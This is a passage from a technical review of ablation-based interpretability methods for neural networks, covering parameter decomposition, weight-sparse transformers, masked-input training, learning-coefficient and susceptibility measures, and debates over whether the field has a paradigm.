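An increase in loss of 0.23 is equivalent to undoing most of the training, even though the increases look small, because models make most of their progress early in training. The needed parts therefore reproduce a much cruder model than the original.

Adversarial removal does more damage, and the damage depends on how long the search runs:

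| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts makes the model far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest that it should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make in practice. That standard is sensible for editing. It is less satisfactory for the claim that the parts are the network's real mechanisms, which the third aim was meant to support.

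### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP block using a small number of active features. A transcoder only approximates the block's output and may compute it differently. VPD's parts stay within the original architecture and, with the leftover term, add up exactly to the original weights.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. This comparison favoured VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. Some received the original model's activations during training, and others received activations altered by earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each method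 raised the loss.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders now beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in, but they did badly under the other conditions. If a transcoder had learned what its MLP block computes, the source of its input should not matter much. The transcoders trained on altered activations had probably also learned to correct one another's errors.

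Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into several narrow ones when they have room for more. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. Giving VPD up to eight times as much room hardly changed the number of parts it used. This is expected under the stricter rule, because narrow duplicates would interfere with one another whenever some of them were left in.

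### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Researchers usually ablate attention one head at a time, but VPD's parts can extend across all the heads in a layer. This difference matters for attending to the previous token, which is a common behaviour. In the model's second layer, head 1 does this most strongly, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. An experimenter looking for a "previous token head" would choose it, although other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

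VPD found two parts responsible for the behaviour in all of these heads, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. A head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. The query and key parts are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. They interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Ablating the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query part made no visible difference.

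Other pairs are more specialised. One query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds to words such as "there", which lets the model recognise phrases like "it is" and "there seems". This happens mostly in one head, and to a lesser extent in a second. The model sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

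The researchers chose these few behaviours by hand, mainly from one layer, but the examples still show that the head can be the wrong unit to ablate. Ablating head 1 would remove part of the previous-token behaviour along with everything else the head does, and leave the rest of that behaviour in neighbouring heads.

### Editing the model by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one of its parts. They found six parts in the third layer's MLP block that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the output vector $U_c$ of one of these parts with a multiple of the direction that raises the logit of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

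They compared this with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, changing the emoticons with less effect on other text. LoRA trained on ten examples affected nearby text less than the hand edit did, but affected text in general more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, since the model happened to have parts that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

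The edit shows that researchers can use a part's label to predict what changing it will do. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, the edit should be treated as only weak evidence that the model handles emoticons *in* that part. To establish that, researchers would need to show that similar edits to other parts work less well.

### Dependence on ablation, cost and stability

Working with weights only partly avoids the need to choose a replacement value for activations, an advantage that Bushnaq and colleagues claim for it. Khemais proves that removing a rank-one part is the same as setting the number it reads to zero, so the choice of zero is built into the method. VPD makes this choice less arbitrary by also testing every strength between zero and full. But a part that has the same output on every input will still count as needed, just as a unit that always outputs 5 looks vital under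 zero ablation. In the bracket example, ablating one attention part in the last layer essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because that part sets the typical size of later activations. Ablating the other attention output parts in that layer's circuit lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

The compute that VPD requires is a more immediate obstacle. Going by the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training took 400,000 steps, and the results are sensitive to several settings, especially the penalty on importance and the learning rates. Nobody has yet applied VPD to a model close in size to those in everyday use, and larger models will probably need larger importance networks and longer adversarial searches.

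The results also vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and untrained parts score 0.01. For the output vectors alone it was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. They doubt that a network must have one correct set of mechanisms, and suggest that many decompositions could be equally faithful to it. If so, researchers would still have to choose among explanations that fit equally well, even with much stricter ablations.

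## Training experiments and measurements without removal

Parameter decomposition searches for simple parts in networks that nobody trained to have them. Researchers can also change the training, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they penalised class selectivity, so that later ablations are easier to interpret. Or they can measure a network's parts without removing any of them.

### Training on masked inputs

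Ablation often puts a network into a state that never occurred in training, and experiments that alter inputs have the same problem. To test an explanation that attributes a classifier's answer to certain words, researchers can mask those words and check whether accuracy falls further than it does when they mask random words. But a model trained only on complete sentences may perform poorly on any sentence with gaps. An earlier remedy was to retrain the model on the masked sentences, which is slow and produces a different model from the one under study.

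Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, made masking part of the original fine-tuning instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 16 classification datasets. Half of each batch of examples stayed complete. For each example in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens at random. The finished classifier has therefore seen everything from complete sentences to blank ones. To test an explanation of its answers, they

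1. rank the tokens by importance and mask, say, the top 10%;
2. rank the remaining tokens again, because masking one of two redundant words makes the other more important, and mask the next 10%;
3. continue until no tokens are left, recording accuracy at each step;
4. compare the results with masking tokens in random order.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that masking the tokens it ranks highest lowers accuracy faster than masking random tokens does. A second test compares the model's internal states on inputs masked this way with its states on randomly masked validation examples. A low p-value suggests that the masked input is unusual, but a high one does not prove that it is normal. Of the nine ranking methods tested, those that mask tokens were generally more faithful than those that use gradients.

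*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls such models "inherently measurable" rather than inherently explainable. The training makes the test fair but does not guarantee that a good explanation exists. The test also covers only input words, so it cannot show which heads or neurons matter. Masking heads or neurons during training would be much like dropout, which tends to spread computations out.

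### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training to make computations less spread out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept from 100%, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single numbers) of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

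They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their units, or nodes, are very small: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node $i$ has a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The search replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

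$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's mean activation over the training text, so this is mean ablation. It adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + k\sum_i m_i$$

where $k$ sets the penalty for each node that stays. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$).

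Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

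A circuit for counting brackets led to a more demanding test. The model predicts whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, using an attention head that averages an "opening bracket" signal over the whole text. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The full model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because nobody had used these failures to find the circuit.

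The choice of replacement value still mattered. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching between matched prompts gave good scores too easily. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact everywhere and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Good scores were much harder to achieve with resampling than with mean ablation, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

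### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Drori then ran four checks on whether the circuits described what the full models do.

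Drori tested the search on a nonsense task. The real task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. There was no reason to think the model had learned this rule, so the search had built a circuit out of parts that served other purposes.

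In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in a circuit for the pronoun task it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only channels that respond strongly to names, so it omits an important step, the head's selective attention to the name.

Two nodes had different roles in a circuit than in the full model. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. The other distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

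Drori tested circuits on new inputs in a simplified IOI task, where the model continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The prompts used to search for circuits always had two names of opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from the gender of the first name, which is the right rule, or from the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found only the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched.

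LayerNorm's rescaling accounts for some of this, because it can give a few remaining nodes the effect of many. Holding the scaling at its normal values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The OpenAI circuits came from mean ablation, so the use of zero ablation limits what Drori's results show about them. A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from the OpenAI team, was surprised by the difference in circuit size, because they had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. The same commenter called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp".

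Another commenter had seen similar problems with parameter decomposition, attributed them to errors that cancel out under joint removal, and recommended adversarial ablation.

Drori concludes that the problem is the search rather than sparse training, which seems right. Gao and colleagues' test of necessity would not expose the changed roles, since a node can be essential to the full model but have a different role there than in the circuit. Using the circuit to predict the full model's behaviour on new inputs would expose many such errors. The bracket circuit passed a test of this kind, but many of Drori's IOI circuits failed one.

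Sparsity does not remove redundancy either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. On average, these circuits reproduced the model's predictions almost exactly. Removing them cut the right token's probability to about 12% of its original value for the median prompt. For some prompts, however, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same token.

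### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. How much they help explain dense models depends on whether the two work in similar ways. The long-list failure suggests they sometimes do. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation is about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds, but models can make the same errors for different reasons.

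Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse and dense models directly. They trained a sparse model alongside maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a particular dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. As with other patches, these results do not show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

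*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explained many of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but this did not work for Pythia-70M, a dense model.

Making a trained model sparse is no substitute for training it to be sparse. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit remained, but the name movers now favoured the wrong name, and the model was right only 17.7% of the time.

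Searches like Gao and colleagues' can run on dense models too. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learned switches for the nodes of Llama-3.2-1B and found very similar circuits with five different random seeds. These results are more stable than Drori's on IOI, but a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

### The refined local learning coefficient

The refined local learning coefficient measures how much the loss rises when the weights of one component, usually an attention head, are changed slightly in many different ways. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

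Hold every other weight in the network fixed, and let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of settings of the head's weights, near their trained values, that raise the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the limit tightens:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

With a single weight, the volume is a length. If changing the weight by $v$ raises the loss by $v^2$, the allowed range has length $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides this length by $\sqrt{2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises by $v^4$, which is flatter near zero, the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a coefficient of 0. Ten weights that each add their own $v^2$ to the loss have a coefficient of 5. The coefficient measures the head's complexity as the number of extra bits needed to specify its weights when the permitted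 rise in loss is halved. An important head can have a low coefficient if it does something simple.

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a real transformer, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(v)] - \ell(v^*)\big), \qquad p(v) \propto \exp\!\big(-n\beta\,\ell(v) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|v - v^*\|^2\big)$$

Here $v^*$ is the head's trained weights, $v$ is a sampled alternative and $\ell$ is the loss. The sampler is more likely to draw weights that keep the loss low and stay close to $v^*$, and $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these tendencies. They used $n\beta = 30$, so an average rise in loss of 0.2 would give a coefficient of 30 × 0.2 = 6.

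They applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, at many points in training. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. Grouping the curves by shape roughly reproduced a classification of the heads by what they do. Besides previous-token heads and induction heads, the model has a current-token head, which attends to the token itself, and "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

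In the second layer, the induction heads had low coefficients, and multigram heads that had memorised more sequences had higher ones. Mostly the same groups appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds.

Calculating the loss on a particular kind of text shows which heads have specialised in it. The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but 1.6 had a much higher one on code, which suggested that it was more specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating each head supported this, since removing 1.6 did the most harm on text with a more code-like structure.

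The estimate assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true values for transformers are unknown, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust only the ranking of the estimates. They could not have grouped the heads confidently from the finished model alone, so the method needs copies of the network saved throughout training.

### Comparison with zero, mean and resample ablation

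Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also ablated each head in the same model throughout training, using zeros, means and values from other inputs. They scored each ablation by how much it raised the loss.

| Head | Refined coefficient | Ablation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 0.1 and 0.4 | Distinct curves | Distinct: scores rise while the induction heads form |
| Current-token head 0.5 | Very distinct | Distinct, but less so; clearest with resampling |
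| Induction head 1.7 | Distinct from multigram heads | Distinct: scores rise as it forms |
| Induction head 1.6 | Distinct from multigram heads | Harder to tell from multigram heads |
| Multigram head 0.0 | Similar to other multigram heads, though higher | Looks like a different type for much of training |
| Multigram head 1.3 | Similar to other multigram heads | An early peak with zero ablation only |

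The three kinds of ablation gave similarly shaped curves, except for head 1.3 and, to a lesser extent, head 0.5. Resampling separated the types best, and its final ranking of the heads was very close to the ranking by coefficient. The differences were small enough that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used mean ablation in the rest of their work.

The disagreement over head 0.0 probably reflects a real change in the head. Early in training it attended to spaces, and later it became an ordinary multigram head. Ablation detected the unusual early role, while the coefficient better indicated the later one.

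This comparison covers one small model, and the team judged the curves largely by eye. Ablation also helped define the types, since the team named the multigram heads after the predictions that got worse when it ablated them. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues add that the coefficient is a kind of ablation, one that makes small, typical changes to the weights instead of replacing an activation. The coefficient avoids the choice between zero and the mean as the replacement value, but the experimenter has to choose $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ instead, and ablation generally takes less compute.

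### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extended this work by asking how a head would respond to a slight change in the training data, such as a little more code. They call the response a susceptibility. Retraining the network for every possible change would be very expensive, but they prove that sampling weights around the existing network is enough:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

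The first expression is the definition. $h$ is the share of new data, and $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is the average rise in loss caused by changes to the head's weights alone. The second expression can be computed without changing the data. $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data.

The new data can be a single token in its context. In a simplified example, a head's weights have two equally likely settings. The first leaves the overall loss unchanged, and the token's loss is 1.0 above the overall loss. The second raises the overall loss by 0.2, and the gap grows to 1.4. The covariance is (0 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.4)/2 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that damage to the head tends to make this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. If the gaps were swapped,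 the value would be +0.02, which they call suppression. In practice, they compare each value with the head's average over many tokens.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the same 3-million-parameter transformer on a large sample of tokens, then looked for the main patterns of variation. These patterns separated the induction heads from the multigram heads without any ablation. The correlation between a token's susceptibility and the effect of ablating the head on that token's loss was very small. They take this to mean that susceptibilities carry new information. A noisy measure would also correlate poorly with ablation, but it would be unlikely to distinguish the known types of head.

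*Patterning* (2026) tested the second-largest of these patterns by giving more or less weight to training examples along it, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. Ablation cannot supply this kind of causal evidence, which connects the circuit to the data that produced it. The experiment does not show what the circuit does in the finished network, and each test requires a new training run. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since used susceptibilities to group tokens, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) has used them to study networks trained on data from physical systems.

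### Reading interactions from weights

Researchers can also estimate how strongly two components are connected without disturbing either. For two attention heads, a composition score uses only the weights:

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\|}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|\;\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|}$$

$W_{OV}^{(1)}$ describes what the earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ describes how the later head determines where to attend. A high score means the later head's keys depend strongly on directions the earlier head writes to. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues saw these scores rise together between multigram heads in the two layers, which suggested that the heads had begun to work together. An ablation supported this. Blocking the first-layer heads' signal to head 1.5, which matches brackets, made nested brackets harder to predict but had little effect on simple ones by the end of training.

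Weights alone cannot show how much a connection matters on real text, so Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also use one ordinary run of the model. Since the residual stream is a sum, they can split an attention head's score for each earlier token into contributions from every earlier component. Adding the same amount to all the scores does not change where the head attends, so a component's interaction score is the standard deviation of its contributions across tokens. A component that adds (3, 3, 3) to the scores of three tokens gets 0, while one that adds (3, 0, 0) gets 1.41. For an MLP block, they use the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

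They checked the scores against knockouts in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each knockout, they subtracted one component's output from the input to all later attention layers or all later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the scores ranked the effects well, with average correlations of 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLP blocks. But they tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

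The method also traces routes back from a particular component. On IOI, it recovered the three main connections that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found by patching, and the right group of heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces. This ranking left out the first layer, whose heads scored high on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. On prompts with three unrelated names, the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30–70 percentage points less often, while the first layer's heads hardly changed. The first layer's heads seem to supply something constant, like the unit that always outputs 5.

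Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that their scores measure what a component contributes, not what would happen without it. One advantage is that no backup component responds, because nothing is removed. For the same reason, exact agreement with knockouts would be the wrong goal for such a score. But separating constant contributions from informative ones required a matched set of prompts, as counterfactual ablation does, and they had no suitable set for the task of completing a later year.

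## The arguments over a new paradigm

Researchers disagree about whether methods like these are a new way of studying networks or repairs to the old one. They take their terms from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who described how one shared approach to a field replaces another.

### Kuhn's account

Kuhn called such an approach a paradigm. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, describes it as a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and summarises Kuhn's account in four phases:

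1. A new field has no agreed theory or body of facts. Eventually most researchers settle on one paradigm.
2. In "normal science", they use the paradigm to solve puzzles. Some results resist explanation, and these anomalies accumulate.
3. With enough anomalies, the field enters a crisis. Researchers question its basic assumptions and try out new theories and methods.
4. Agreement gradually forms around a new paradigm that deals better with the anomalies, and normal science resumes.

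A puzzle is a problem that researchers can solve with the concepts they already have, while an anomaly is one they repeatedly fail to solve that way. The two can look alike at first. Nineteenth-century astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so they proposed another unknown planet, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

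Two conflicting ablation results are therefore not automatically an anomaly. That depends on whether existing concepts can explain the conflict.

### Sharkey's case for a crisis

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it is still in the first phase. Sharkey, whose team develops parameter decomposition, argues instead that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought as the activity of networks of simple units. In this view, the field inherited the idea that networks "represent" things, and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. It also inherited standards for what counts as a contribution, and these applied equally when neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston and when interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to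 Donald Trump.

In Sharkey's account, interpretability also inherited the use of causal interventions from neuroscience, so ablation is part of the paradigm itself. Interpretability researchers ablate parts of networks much as neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate parts of brains.

Sharkey divides the field's history into two smaller paradigms, or "waves". First-wave researchers, from about 2012 to 2021, set out to show that networks contained interpretable structure at all. They ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the second wave, researchers explained these neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Sharkey thinks that this wave entered a crisis in 2025, and lists its anomalies:

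- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features need several dimensions, and there is no general way to identify them or tell where one ends.
- The theory does not explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small sparse autoencoders miss features, while the features in large ones turn out not to be basic units.
- General features split into narrow ones, or lose some of their cases to more specific features.
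- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- Sparse autoencoders have given mixed results on practical tasks.

Conflicting ablation results are not on the list. The closest item is about representations that span several heads, since ablating one head may then remove only a fraction of a behaviour. Most of the other items concern how sparse autoencoders divide up activations. Those problems would remain even if all ablation results agreed, and solving them would not help an experimenter choose between zero and mean ablation. Sharkey's argument may still be right, but conflicting ablation results do little to support it.

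The claim of a crisis is also partly a matter of judgement. Sharkey calls it a feeling, dates it largely to one set of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and says that good work continues within the second wave. Some problems in the same history look more like puzzles. For example, sparse autoencoders tended to underestimate how active a feature is, a problem called "shrinkage", and several teams modified the autoencoders in response.

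### The exchange with Shai

Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition could resolve these anomalies, at least in theory. It defines a mechanism as a simple part of the network's weights and a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism, so it starts from computations and derives representations from them. Features should split less because the parts have to sum to the original weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder can always add more features.

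Work by Bushnaq and colleagues a year later partly supports this. Their parts split much less than transcoder features did, and some extended across all the heads in a layer. But they decomposed each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, so researchers still have to piece together any mechanism that spans several matrices or needs several dimensions.

Adam Shai commented on Sharkey's post that the approach sounded much like the second wave with parameters in place of activations. Shai rewrote a passage of the post to describe an imaginary new paradigm called "activation decomposition", which defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations, and the argument read about as well as before. Sharkey denied having called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave, in the post. The method keeps most second-wave ideas because it is meant to fix that wave's anomalies,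 though Sharkey expects it to clear up confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit".

Shai's suspicion is well founded as far as ablation goes. Khemais proved that deleting directions from one component's output weights has the same effect as deleting them from the activation those weights read. Parameter decomposition changes which explanations are acceptable, since the parts have to add up to the real weights and survive many combinations of removals. This stricter standard is a real difference, but it does not need a new paradigm.

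Shai's larger worry is that the inherited framework is wrong. The difficulty of experimenting on brains might explain the slow progress of computational neuroscience, but language models are easy to experiment on, so Shai takes the limited progress there as weak evidence against the framework. Sharkey agrees that the framework may be wrong but sees no reason to think the right one is far from current ideas. Neuroscientists have similar doubts. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) suggests that explaining complex behaviour may require a new concept of "understanding".

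### Is there a paradigm to replace?

Another commenter on Sharkey's post asked what to call a field, if not pre-paradigmatic, when it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Shai suspected that most people who use the word mean something like this. Sharkey conceded that the answer depends on the comparison, and that the field could well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning rather than of neuroscience.

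Some researchers think the field lacks a good paradigm, one that explains existing results, applies widely and gives later work something to build on. The mathematical description of transformers as sums of components does all three, but at a very low level, like a complete account of an animal's chemistry when the question is what the animal is trying to do. The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions is closer to the right level, but makes few firm predictions. If a search for a direction fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, but it is also possible that the data are poor or that the network doesn't use the concept.

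This argument bears more directly on ablation. Without a shared theory, one result can support several incompatible explanations, as with the transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed. But even without such a theory, Jonas and Kording knew what was wrong with calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" and suggested a better experiment. When a result is ambiguous, researchers need a more specific hypothesis and another test. A general theory of networks would help them choose both, but they can often do so without one.

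Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, made the opposite diagnosis in 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. On this view, the field had mistaken what Kuhn called a puzzle for an anomaly, and can now return to normal science on neurons and circuits.

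Others doubt this. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

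If Cammarata is right, some ablations become easier to interpret, because removing a neuron with only one function should not disturb unrelated tasks. But a neuron that is easy to describe may still be unimportant, as the experiments on class-selective neurons showed. And backup heads would still compensate when the name movers are ablated, even if every neuron had only one function.

### Paradigms beyond post-hoc and intrinsic explanation

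*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, by Madsen and colleagues, uses "paradigm" in a different sense, for each of two camps within interpretability. The "intrinsic" camp believes that researchers can explain only models designed to be explained, such as decision trees. The "post-hoc" camp believes that they can explain an ordinary model after training it. Ablation experiments are post-hoc. For Kuhn, a paradigm is what a field shares, so the term fits two rival camps awkwardly, but the paper's argument does not depend on it.

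Madsen and colleagues think that both intrinsic and post-hoc approaches have failed. Intrinsic designs usually constrain only part of a network and leave the rest opaque. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others then show to be unreliable. For example, rankings of the most important input words often conflict, and probes have found linguistic properties in untrained models about as well as in trained ones.

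Madsen and colleagues describe three alternatives, all of which change the training. One is to train models whose explanations are easy to test, as with the classifiers that learned from masked sentences. Another is to train a model so that a particular method of explaining it becomes accurate, sometimes by training a second model to produce the explanations. That can go wrong if the second model's explanation encodes the answer. For example, a second model that selects which words a review classifier receives could select the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The classifier could then get the answer from the word's position alone. The third alternative is for a model to explain itself in words, but Madsen and colleagues know of no way to make such explanations faithful.

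Only one part of this case, the problem of off-distribution inputs, comes from ablation, and training on masked sentences is a sensible remedy for it. The rest concerns disagreements between other kinds of explanation, few of which involve removing a component. Past failures are a reason to suspect post-hoc methods, but as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot show that no such method will ever work.

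### Falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos complained instead, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that researchers relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and too seldom stated a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. One of their examples was a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. It attracted a lot of attention, but a later study found that ablating it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

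They show how to improve a hypothesis in stages:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Testable, but finding such neurons shows little |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names a cause and an experiment |
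| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Predicts which images suffer and by how much |

A competing hypothesis to the strong version is that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, ablating a direction that represents curves across many neurons should do more harm than ablating single neurons.

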